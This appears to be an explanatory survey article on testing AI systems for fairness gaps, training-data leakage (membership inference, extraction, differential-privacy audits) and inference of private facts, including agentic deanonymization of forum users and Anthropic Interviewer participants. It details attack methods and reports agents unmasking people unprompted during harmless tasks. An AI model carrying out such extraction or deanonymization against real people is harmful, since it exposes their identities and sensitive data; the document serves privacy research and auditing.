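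A larger sample does not help if the people who decline to state their group differ from those who state it. Suppose 1,000 members of the smaller group would have stayed and the tool wrongly flags 150 of them, a rate of 15%. If half of the flagged people withhold their group but only a tenth of the others do, the vendor sees 75 flagged people out of 840. The rate appears to be about 9%, lower than the other group's 10%.

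Wrong answers about group membership also usually make gaps harder to detect. If a fifth of the people recorded in the smaller group actually belong to the larger one, and the errors are unrelated to the tool's decisions, the smaller group's measured rate falls from 15% to 14%. Detecting this narrower gap takes about 1,030 people per group.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, studied audits that recommend a method for reducing bias. Hiding some of the demographic labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons. More worryingly, rerunning the audit with no labels missing and a new random seed changed it in 53.8%. These results don't show that missing data is harmless, because Tomar hid the labels only from the methods that adjust the model and kept all of them for the evaluation.

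### Why the criteria conflict

More data would not have settled the most famous dispute about algorithmic fairness. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labeled black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, using an identity that connects four quantities within a group:

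- p, the base rate
- PPV, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are right (one minus the false discovery rate)
- FNR, the false negative rate, which is the share of people for whom the outcome is true that the model fails to flag
- FPR, the false positive rate

In a group of N people, the outcome is true for Np of them. The model correctly flags all of these except the share it misses, so the number of true positives is:

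TP = Np × (1 − FNR)

PPV is TP / (TP + FP), where FP is the number of false positives. Rearranging gives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate divides FP by the N(1 − p) people for whom the outcome is not true. N cancels, which leaves:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates (FPR) must differ too, unless the model makes no false positives or never flags anyone correctly. For example, if PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, a base rate of 30% means the model correctly flags 210 of the 300 people for whom the outcome is true. At that PPV, it must flag 350 people, so it wrongly flags 140 of the other 700, an FPR of 20%. With a base rate of 10%, it correctly flags 70 of 100 people and wrongly flags about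 47 of the other 900, an FPR of about 5%.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

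In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) extend the conflict to scores. They consider three requirements across groups: the same distribution of scores, the same distribution among people with the same outcome, and the same meaning for each score. When base rates differ, no score can meet any two of these unless it is perfect or useless. They also prove that a model can satisfy any finite checklist of criteria and still violate another one if the groups' data differ at all. This result seems less troubling in practice, because the criterion the model violates may be one that nobody has reason to care about.

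### What the theorem does not show

Chouldechova's identity rules out exact equality on all the measures at once, but a model can improve on one criterion without getting worse on another. Suppose the vendor finds better information about applicants, and PPV rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in both groups while FNR stays at 0.3. The false positive rates fall from 20% and 5% to 7.5% and 2%, so fewer people in each group lose an interview by mistake, and the gap between the groups shrinks from about 15 percentage points to less than 6.

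A tool can come close to equality on several measures even when base rates differ. With base rates of 30% and 20%, it could have a PPV of 75% in one group and 70% in the other, an FNR of 30% in both, and false positive rates of 10% and 7.5%, so that no measure differs by more than 5 points. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, found many such combinations when base rates differ by less than 20 points. They also found such combinations for most of the tasks they report from five real datasets, though not for a German exam in Ukraine where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones. Near-equality is harder to reach across intersecting groups because their base rates usually differ more.

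Their experiments used the known outcomes to search for lists of people that would satisfy the criteria. The results therefore show that such lists exist, but a developer may not be able to train a model that finds them. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) offer more practical evidence in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. They adjusted the outputs of trained models and improved several supposedly incompatible criteria together, with little loss of performance.

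However, narrowing the gap between groups can make a model less accurate, even for the group it serves worst. Tomar tested a method that equalizes error rates by giving each group its own threshold. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and in the worst-served subgroup. A vendor should therefore publish each group's error rates as well as the gap between them.

Confirming that two groups' false positive rates are nearly equal also takes a large test. If the true rates are 10% and 7.5%, the test needs about 2,000 people from each group who would have stayed to show that the rates differ by less than 5 percentage points. If one group makes up 2% of applicants and 20% of its members would leave, the vendor would need a random sample of about 125,000 applicants.

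## Attacks used to measure what a model reveals about its training data

Like a fairness test, a privacy test compares two groups of people: members, whose records were in the training data, and non-members, whose records were not. If nobody can tell the two groups apart by studying the model, it reveals nothing about any one person's record. Testers check this by attacking the model themselves and counting how often they succeed.

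### Membership inference as a measurement

The tester first needs records known to be either in or out of the training data. The developer can create these by splitting a dataset at random, training the model on one half and holding back the other. Because the halves differ only by chance, a consistent difference in the model's behavior on them must come from training.

The tester then scores each record for signs that the model was trained on it. The simplest score uses the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, because models usually have a lower loss on records they were trained on. But a model can also have a low loss on a very ordinary record that was not in its training data. A stronger method, the likelihood ratio attack, corrects for this with reference models. The tester trains these in the same way as the original, some with the record and some without, and scores the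 record by which set the original resembles more. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues point out in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) that this takes tens to hundreds of reference models, each requiring about as much computation to train as the original.

Finally, the tester chooses a threshold and flags every record that scores above it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members flagged. A lower threshold raises both. Testers usually set the threshold so that the FPR is very low, often 0.1%, and report the TPR at that level. Random guessing at that FPR would flag 0.1% of members, so a TPR of 5% is fifty times the rate expected from guessing.

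### Why an average hides the records most at risk

Suppose an attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members identifies 100 unusual members with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. Its accuracy is 50.25%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it has exposed 100 people. The leak is easier to see at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where the attack's true positive rate is about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

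*PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) presents a privacy-testing toolkit from Meta and tries it on a model that classifies small photographs. The likelihood ratio attack was right about 57% of the time when judging whether a photograph had been used in training. But at a strict threshold that caught only 1% of the training photographs, the toolkit's estimate implies that the attack flagged them about 11 times as often as photographs not used in training.

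The training records most at risk tend to be outliers, such as the record of a patient with a rare combination of conditions. A model can predict an ordinary record well without having trained on it, but it may predict an outlier well only if it has memorized that record. Dodd and colleagues found that the most exposed image records were those on which the model's loss was low after training on them but would have been high otherwise.

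They used this pattern to estimate the risk without any reference models. When training has given many outliers a low loss, high losses remain common among non-members but become rare among members. The size of that difference predicted the likelihood ratio attack's TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points across ten types of image classifier. A related measure had a typical error of 1.8 points for small language models. A developer could use such estimates to compare versions of a model during development, but the estimates describe the model as a whole and do not show whose records are exposed.

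An auditor also has an advantage over a real attacker, because the auditor knows which records were in the training data and can use that knowledge to tune the attack. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call this "audit mode" in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*. In "attack mode", an outsider has to tune the attack on other data. An audit therefore measures the worst a given attack could do, which may be more than an outsider would achieve.

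### Extraction tests

An extraction test checks whether a model will reproduce a training record, which is usually a worse leak than revealing that the record was in the training data. Testers usually give the model the start of a training passage and compare what it writes next with the original, as Google did with VaultGemma. Most developers use greedy sampling, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, and count a passage as memorized only if the continuation matches exactly.

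*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how checking only a model's greedy output, which always uses the most likely next token, misses memorized text. In one example, the open model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation right. The correct 37th token ranked second, so the greedy output went wrong from there. With random sampling, which many chatbots use, the model produced all 50 tokens 16.2% of the time, so someone who tried 14 times would have more than a 90% chance of getting the full text.

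The tester can calculate the chance of success directly from the model's token probabilities, without running all those attempts. Hayes and colleagues did this for 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection of a bankrupt company's messages that was part of Pythia's training data.

| Model | Extracted with one greedy output | Most that repeated random sampling could extract |
|---|---|---|
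| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

With enough attempts, a model might produce a passage by luck, so the same test was also run on emails that Pythia had not seen. After 500,000 attempts per passage, the smaller model had a 90% chance of reproducing 4.4% of the training passages but only 0.3% of the unseen ones. Most of the matches must therefore come from memorization. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) recommends setting a minimum probability so that testers don't count text a model could have produced without memorizing it.

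The greedy test can also exaggerate the risk. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of passages that a user has at least an even chance of extracting stays below the greedy rate until about 17 attempts. The test can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model, under the greedy test, but repeated sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo. To be useful, an extraction result therefore has to include the number of attempts.

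Counting only exact matches underestimates memorization. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* found roughly 24 times as much approximate memorization as exact memorization. A medical letter reproduced with one word changed is not an exact match, but it could still reveal the patient's diagnosis.

### Planted test records

Testers can also plant invented records, called canaries, in the training data. Suppose a hospital adds an invented patient with a random six-digit reference number. After training, the tester ranks all one million possible numbers by the probability the model assigns them. If the model has learned nothing about the true number, that number's rank will average about 500,000. If the true number ranks first, the model has memorized it, and an attacker who tried the numbers in order of probability would need only one guess.

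Canaries expose no real person, and because the number in each one is random, the model cannot have worked it out from context. However, they only measure the risk to similar records. A model may be less likely to reveal an invented patient who appears once than a real one whose details appear in twenty letters. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers were easier to extract the more often they appeared in the training data, and that the greedy test also underestimated extraction by more as repetition increased.

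### Personal data recovered in other languages

Most of these tests use English prompts for English training data. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (October 2026), Nazare, Profico and colleagues tested whether models would reveal the same personal data when prompted in another language. They took Twitter handles, email addresses and phone numbers from English web pages, along with the text before each one, and translated that text into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

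The table shows how many items two of the seven models completed correctly. Llama 3.2 3B is multilingual, while GPT-J 6B learned mainly from English. The percentages compare the Italian count with the English one.

| Data (number tested) | Llama, English | Llama, Italian | GPT-J, English | GPT-J, Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handles (9,005) | 548 | 501 (91%) | 1,020 | 450 (44%) |
| Email addresses (4,695) | 329 | 192 (58%) | 726 | 114 (16%) |
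| Phone numbers (3,000) | 388 | 103 (27%) | 495 | 16 (3%) |

The models had probably not seen the translations before. Nazare and colleagues searched the web for 200 translations for each type of data and found no exact or close matches. Nobody outside the developer can confirm that the English originals were in Llama's training data, although the results suggest that at least some were.

The Twitter figures may overstate memorization, because a handle often resembles a nearby name and a model could guess it. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, so the 103 that Llama completed from Italian text are more convincing evidence of memorization, even though there are fewer of them.

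Wording mattered more than language. When the researchers paraphrased the English text, the models produced about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses as with the original wording. Paraphrasing in another language cut the number to about a tenth. An attacker who doesn't have the original page would therefore recover much less than these tests did. Developers still have reason to test in several languages, because a fix may work only in the language they tested. Nazare and colleagues cite earlier work in which facts that developers had removed from a model in English usually remained in Spanish or Chinese.

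Extraction and membership inference can also lead to different conclusions about which model is riskier. *The Model's Language Matters* compared small models trained further on medical sentences. With five-word prompts, the Italian model reproduced more than 8,000 distinct pieces of training text and the English one fewer than 1,000. But membership inference was most accurate in English, at 59%, compared with 51–54% in Italian and Spanish. The study used a different base model for each language, so the languages themselves may not explain the differences. It also ran the two attacks on different kinds of model. Still, a developer who ran only one of the tests would have reached a conclusion that the other test contradicted.

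### What differential privacy guarantees

All these tests depend on the attack, and a better attack might reveal more. Differential privacy is a guarantee against every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet. It applies to a training procedure M that involves some randomness. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of models that the training could produce. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if:

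P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. If ε (epsilon) is 0.1, the factor is 1.1, so the record makes almost no difference. If ε is 2, the factor is 7.4, and if ε is 8, it is almost 3,000.

Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model learns. At each step of training, every example pushes the model's adjustable numbers up or down. The training program limits the size of each push (clipping), adds the pushes together and then adds random noise. The noise hides the contribution of any single example, and a mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε based on the amount of noise.

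### Turning an attack into a lower limit

An attack can check that proof from the other direction. Let D contain a particular record and D′ be the same dataset without it. Let S be all the trained models that would lead the attack to flag the record as a member. P(M(D) ∈ S) is then the attack's true positive rate, and P(M(D′) ∈ S) is its false positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives:

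TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives a lower limit on ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Suppose the TPR is 5%, the FPR is 0.1% and δ is 0.00001. The fraction (TPR − δ)/FPR is about 50, and its natural logarithm is 3.9. If these rates are exact, a developer's claim that ε is at most 2 is false.

But the tester only has estimates of the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR). Suppose the attack flagged 50 of 1,000 members and one of 1,000 non-members. A single false positive gives a very uncertain estimate of the FPR. With exact (Clopper–Pearson) limits at a joint confidence of at least 95%, the TPR could be as low as 3.7% and the FPR as high as 0.56%. The lower limit on ε is then ln(0.037/0.0056), or about 1.9, which doesn't refute the developer's claim of 2. If the same rates came from 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, the lower limit would be about 3.2, which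 would refute it.

Small audits also limit the lower bound a tester can establish for ε. Even if the attack classified all 2,000 records correctly, as it would for a model that leaked everything, the tester could show only that ε is at least 5.6.

The proof and the audit therefore limit ε from opposite sides. If the proof gives an upper limit of 8 and the audit gives a lower limit of 1, the true value is between them. The proof's limit may be too high, or the attack may be too weak. If the audit's lower limit is above the proven upper limit, there is probably a mistake in the proof or the code. A low audit result never proves that a model is private, because a stronger attack might have given a higher one.

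### How an audit exposed a faulty implementation

In 2022, the developers of a new training method claimed that it offered very strong privacy, with an ε of 0.21, about 30 times better than earlier methods. The resulting model still recognized handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested the privacy claim by training 100,000 models on the 60,000 training images and another 100,000 on the same images plus one mislabeled image.

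The attack flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. If ε had been 0.21, as claimed, the first number could have been at most about 1.2 times the second, but it was 28 times as large. After allowing for chance with extremely strict confidence limits, the auditors concluded that ε was at least 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

The fault was in the code, which processed images in batches of 4,096 and divided by the batch size once too often when it calculated how much noise to add. This made the noise 4,096 times too weak. The method's developers accepted the finding and began to fix the code. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

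Similar faults have appeared since. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) found that a regression tool in the open-source library Diffprivlib underestimated how much one record could affect the result. In software from the company MOSTLY AI, the true ε was sometimes twice the reported one. Audits can also miss faults. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes how the standard auditing method failed to detect a bug that biased the noise.

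### Audits with many, one or no extra training runs

Tramèr and colleagues trained so many models because the formula for the lower limit treats each training run as one trial. Training many models gives the most straightforward evidence, but nobody could afford to train a large language model thousands of times.

A one-run audit uses many canaries instead. The auditor tosses a coin for each one to decide whether to include it, trains the model once and then guesses which canaries were included. According to Melis and colleagues, if δ is zero, the auditor can do no better than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For an ε of 0.5, that is 62%. An auditor who got 650 of 1,000 guesses right could therefore reject, with 95% confidence, a claim that ε is at most 0.5.

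Auditing with one training run costs far less than auditing with many, but it can be less sensitive. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) tested a program with a similar batch-size mistake. An earlier one-run method caught the mistake only when the claimed ε was small, while the paper's own method caught it at every ε tested. The new method's success and the cost of canaries both depend on access to the training process, which outsiders rarely have.

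An outsider may have to use a zero-run audit, which compares known members of the training data, such as old Wikipedia pages, with text the model cannot have seen, such as newer pages. But old and new text differ anyway. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an audit whose members are all books from before 2020 and whose non-members are all books from after 2023. An attack could separate the two groups by vocabulary alone, and the audit would wrongly report a leak in a model that revealed nothing.

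This mistake has affected published research. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) reports that one study found a simple word-counting program could separate members from non-members in widely used tests almost perfectly, without using the model. Cebere and colleagues correct for this by estimating how well an auditor could guess membership from the text alone and not counting that part as leakage from the model. If the member and non-member texts overlap too little, the corrected audit can't detect real leaks.

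Another common mistake is to try several thresholds and report the one that gives the highest lower limit. That limit may be high by chance, just as one of 60 groups tested for discrimination will probably look bad by chance. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed earlier audits and found that their lower limits exceeded the proven upper limits up to four times as often as the stated confidence level allowed. Valid lower limits were 5% to 93% smaller. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this mistake by choosing their threshold on separate models, which they then discarded.

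The PrivacyGuard toolkit calculates a 95% interval for ε at many thresholds and reports the highest upper bound as its summary figure. This may be a sensible warning for a cautious developer, but it cannot prove a violation because that would require a lower bound on ε.

### A large model trained with differential privacy

Google's VaultGemma, which has a billion parameters, is a test of whether this guarantee is practical for language models. Its proven limit is an ε of 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, with a δ of about one in ten billion. By the formula above, no attack with an FPR of 0.1% could identify more than about 0.74% of the training sequences. Google's team found no memorization in about a million samples, but detected some in every earlier Gemma model they compared with VaultGemma, all trained without differential privacy.

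The extraction test is consistent with the guarantee but weak evidence that the team implemented it correctly. A model with a much higher ε might also fail to reproduce any of the sampled passages, particularly if the test tries each passage only once. An audit with canaries would be a more direct check.

The guarantee treats each copy of a repeated text separately, so the limit for a document that appears seven times is seven times as high, an ε of 14. The factor e^ε is then more than a million, which is no protection in practice. The same applies to a person whose address appears on seven web pages.

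The privacy guarantee greatly reduced the model's performance. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, *VaultGemma* reports a score of 11%, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model without the guarantee, and 6% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that 39.5% of the factual claims VaultGemma wrote on science topics were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. A developer who needs an accurate model may therefore have to choose a weaker guarantee or none, and rely more on attacks to measure what the model reveals about its training data.

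### Is membership inference a realistic threat?

Some researchers think that membership inference exaggerates the danger. In March 2026, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, argued that an attack is a genuine threat only if it meets five conditions:

- The result would disclose something sensitive.
- The model is not overfitted, meaning that its accuracy on training data is at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data.
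- The model is accurate enough that someone would really use it.
- At least 95% of the people the attack flags are members.
- The attack is affordable.

One review of influential attacks on classification models found that none posed a serious threat under the conditions it considered. It concluded that developers who rely on membership inference to measure privacy risk may give up accuracy for protection they don't need.

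The fourth condition is hard to meet because most people are not in any given training set. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 people are in the training set, and an attack flags 5% of members and 0.1% of non-members. It flags 50 members and 9 non-members, so 85% of its flags are correct. If only 100 of the people are members, that share falls to 34%. PrivacyGuard's demonstration would also fail the review's conditions. Its model counts as overfitted because its accuracy was 97% on training data and 85% on new data. The attack also required seven reference models, which the review classes as a high cost.

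These are good reasons not to treat a successful laboratory attack as a forecast of real harm, but less convincing reasons to ignore the records most at risk. The 10% figure applies to an attacker who checks people at random. A man who has seen his neighbor enter an HIV clinic may already think there is a 50% chance that the clinic's model was trained on her record. With the same true and false positive rates, a flag from the attack would raise that chance to 98%.

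The first condition also seems too strict for such cases. Jebreel and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot be sure of a person's private attributes unless the training data covers a whole population, in which case everyone is a member and there is nothing to infer. But they acknowledge that membership can itself be sensitive when the dataset is, for example, a list of patients in addiction treatment. They also accept that some records remain vulnerable even when a model is not overfitted, so an attack that fails on almost everyone can still expose a few people.

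Evidence that membership inference works on large language models is mixed. Al Sahili and colleagues summarize work in which common attacks did little better than guessing when members and non-members came from the same source. A stronger attack succeeded against models of up to a billion parameters, but had limited success when the models were trained on each text only once. The same work found that the records most vulnerable to membership inference were not necessarily the easiest to extract.

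That last finding is consistent with a basic argument for these tests, which is that if nobody can tell whether a record was in the training data, nobody can extract it either. The argument holds for the best possible attack, but a tester has only the attacks that exist. Membership inference is therefore useful to developers, especially for comparing models or checking a claimed ε, but it cannot replace an extraction test.

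### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

These measurements can have legal consequences. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. In 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to make enforcement consistent across Europe, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* that national regulators should decide case by case.

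A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in its training data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both conditions apply to every person in the training data, and regulators should consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. A model built to provide personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

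The GDPR does not apply to the use of an anonymous model if that use involves no personal data. The EDPB takes this view even if the developer broke the law when training the model, as long as the model is anonymous by the time someone uses it. The developer can still be punished for the original violation.

The opinion does not set a numerical threshold for "insignificant" or treat any single kind of evidence as conclusive. Because the conditions protect every individual, an average attack accuracy of 50% would not be enough, and a random extraction check could easily miss the few people at risk. Better evidence would include a low true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, with separate results for unusual records, and extraction tests that allow for repeated attempts, near matches and other languages. The strongest evidence would probably be a small proven ε that covers all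 the data about any one person, together with an audit of the code. VaultGemma's guarantee would not be enough alone, because it covers sequences rather than people.

The amount of testing needed also depends on who can use the model. The EDPB accepts that regulators may require less resistance to attack from a model that only employees can use than from a public one. Hayes and colleagues' results support this, because someone who downloads a model can make unlimited attempts, whereas an employer can limit its staff to a few. The same model could therefore pass as an internal tool but fail as a public release. Regulators should also take new technology into account, so a better attack developed after release could undermine a claim that the model is anonymous.

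Even a model that met both conditions could still deduce private facts about people who were never in its training data.

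## Tests of whether a model can infer private facts and identities

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a comment from an online forum. The writer complained about always getting stuck at an intersection on the way to work, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, because drivers there are known for this maneuver.

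GPT-4 needed only the comment and general knowledge about Melbourne, not memorized facts about the writer, so extraction tests and membership inference cannot detect this ability. This kind of inference can expose anyone whose words somebody gives to the model.

### Guessing attributes from ordinary writing

Staab and colleagues collected 520 public Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labeling them with eight attributes, such as age, income and place of birth, where they could infer them. GPT-4's first guess matched their labels 85.5% of the time, even though the human labelers could use search engines and see which Reddit communities the comments came from, and the model could not. The researchers estimated that the model was 240 times as fast as the human labelers and cost a hundredth as much.

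The labels were themselves inferences, so the score measures agreement with careful human readers. Nobody asked the writers whether the labels were true.

The safeguards of the time gave little protection. After commercial software removed places, dates, ages and similar details from the comments, GPT-4 still got the location right 55% of the time, down from 86%, partly by using regional phrases. Models also rarely refused to make such guesses. Google's refused most often, at 10.7% of requests, and Meta's never did.

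Those models are long out of date, but removing identifying phrases still protects people poorly. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested anonymization methods on 675 legal and online documents. Even when a method masked over 90% of the identifying phrases, it sometimes protected as few as 33% of personal facts from being inferred by a model. Methods designed to protect a document's main subject left the other people in it substantially more exposed.

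An assistant with access to a user's private information can also reveal it without stating it. For example, it might book a hotel for a user with diabetes and ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built 950 such cases from invented users, each with one sensitive attribute and a routine task that did not require revealing it. A second model, playing the recipient, read the assistant's reply and guessed the attribute. Because some guesses would be right by luck, the researchers repeated the tasks with the sensitive records removed and subtracted the recipient's success rate in those runs from its original rate.

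When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stated the private fact in fewer than 1% of cases. But after the subtraction, the recipient could still infer the fact within three guesses from at least one of five replies in 16% to 25% of cases. A test that only searched the replies for words such as "diabetes" would have missed nearly all of these cases.

### From attributes to names

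A few ordinary attributes can be enough to identify someone. Zip code, birth date and gender together singled out 87% of the US population in older research cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). People who write under pseudonyms have mostly been safe because combining such clues took an investigator hours. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues reported how well AI agents, which can search the web and work through many steps on their own, combine them.

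To measure success, the researchers needed people whose identities they knew, but they did not want to unmask forum users who had chosen to stay anonymous. They therefore used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their public profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent a description of each person based on what remained. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, so 90% of its identifications were right, a measure called precision. Each profile cost between $1 and $4.

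These numbers may overstate the danger to people who are trying to hide. Someone who links to a LinkedIn page has little reason to avoid mentioning an employer or a city. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common among truly anonymous users, because a well-calibrated attacker can decline to answer. Precision would still fall, because the agent would identify fewer people correctly. If it again named 25 people wrongly but only 23 correctly, fewer than half of its identifications would be right.

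They also split single Reddit accounts in two and tested whether a system could match the halves. The correct matches are known without anyone's real name, but the halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that someone deliberately keeps separate. In a test on film discussions, the system matched 8.5% of users overall at 90% precision. It matched only 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both halves but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, so the average is a poor measure of the risk to people who post a lot.

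Some models can name a writer without searching the web. Iyyer (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public. The model's accuracy depended on how much of the person's other writing was in its training data, so the ability comes partly from training and partly from inference. The reviewers had probably published far more than most people, and the 55% would not apply to someone who rarely writes online.

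*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes linked people to their identities during harmless tasks, without being asked to. A developer who tests only with requests to unmask someone would miss this.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they used AI. The participants had consented to publication, and Anthropic had redacted some details. But the interviewer had asked the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output, and such a description can identify someone almost as well as a name.

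In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (January 2026), Li found 24 transcripts in which scientists mentioned published work. A model with web search reported very high confidence in a match for seven of them. Li compared each of the seven transcripts with the matched publication and accepted six matches. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

Li recovered six publications, though Lermen and colleagues describe them as six identities. A dissertation identifies the interviewee because it has one author, but a paper with several authors may only narrow the possibilities. Lermen's team then ran its own agent on 33 transcripts in which scientists discussed past research. The agent named 11 people. The team judged nine of the names correct and rejected the other two because the transcripts contradicted those people's academic profiles.

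Neither team had a list of participants to check against. Li looked for matches on fine details such as methods, timelines and the makeup of the research team, and such matches are unlikely to be coincidental. But a human checker relies on some of the same details that led the model to the candidate, so the check is not fully independent. Lermen and colleagues say it is impossible to fully verify the accuracy of either study.

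In October 2026, *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 transcripts. A first pass gave 124 high-confidence answers, but 60 pointed to Anthropic's dataset instead of a person. After repeated runs, Wen and Li kept 43 matches, or 3.4% of the transcripts, nearly all because the same person came up in at least three of four runs. Repeating the search filters out random errors but would not remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

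Some participants could be embarrassed or worse if their colleagues recognized them. Li found interviews in which scientists criticized collaborators, doubted their own technical skills, or described using AI in ways that might break the rules of their institution or journal. The day after the release, Li told Anthropic about the matches and suggested that it withdraw the dataset, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again.

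Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and had been warned not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing further by January 8. Its position is hard to reconcile with the script for the general workforce interviews, which included an assurance that answers would not be "personally attributed" to participants. A participant could easily have taken that as a promise of anonymity.

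### Synthetic interviews with known answers

Wen and Li created 822 synthetic interviews to test models on cases with known answers. Each was based on a real person who had taken questions from the public on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. The researchers put real career details into invented conversations and removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones, and were right 49.3% of the time.

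Wen and Li tested 15 combinations of model and settings. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Three models that anyone can download did so in 15% to 28% without web search. When a search brought up the right person's name, the agents identified that person 91% of the time, so the main obstacle was finding the right page.

The risk also varied widely by profession. On average across the 15 combinations, the models correctly and confidently identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Professors' affiliations and publications are public and distinctive, while many actors share the same film credits. Because everyone in the test had publicized themselves online, Wen and Li warn against treating the results as estimates for the whole population.

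They then tried several defenses on 143 of the interviews, each already identified by at least one model. The table shows average accuracy across 12 combinations of model and settings.

| Defense | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Software masks names, places and similar terms | 62.0% |
| The same masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| False details replace some of the true ones | 34.2% |
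| The model receives an instruction to protect privacy | 21.6% |

The privacy instruction worked best by this measure, but it mainly changed what the models put in their answers. In 37% of the cases where a model declined to name anyone, its searches had already returned the person's name. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never named the right person under the instruction, so a tester who checked only its final answers would have given it a perfect score. But the name appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews, and someone who could see those results might quickly identify the person.

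### When few of the people searched for are there

The people in these tests could all, in principle, be found. A real search may cover many people who have no account to find, and every match for one of them is wrong. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision. With simpler letters, it is:

precision = πc / [πc + πw + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the share of the people searched for who are in the candidate pool. Of those people, the system matches a share c correctly and a share w to the wrong account. Of the people not in the pool, it matches a share f to someone else's account.

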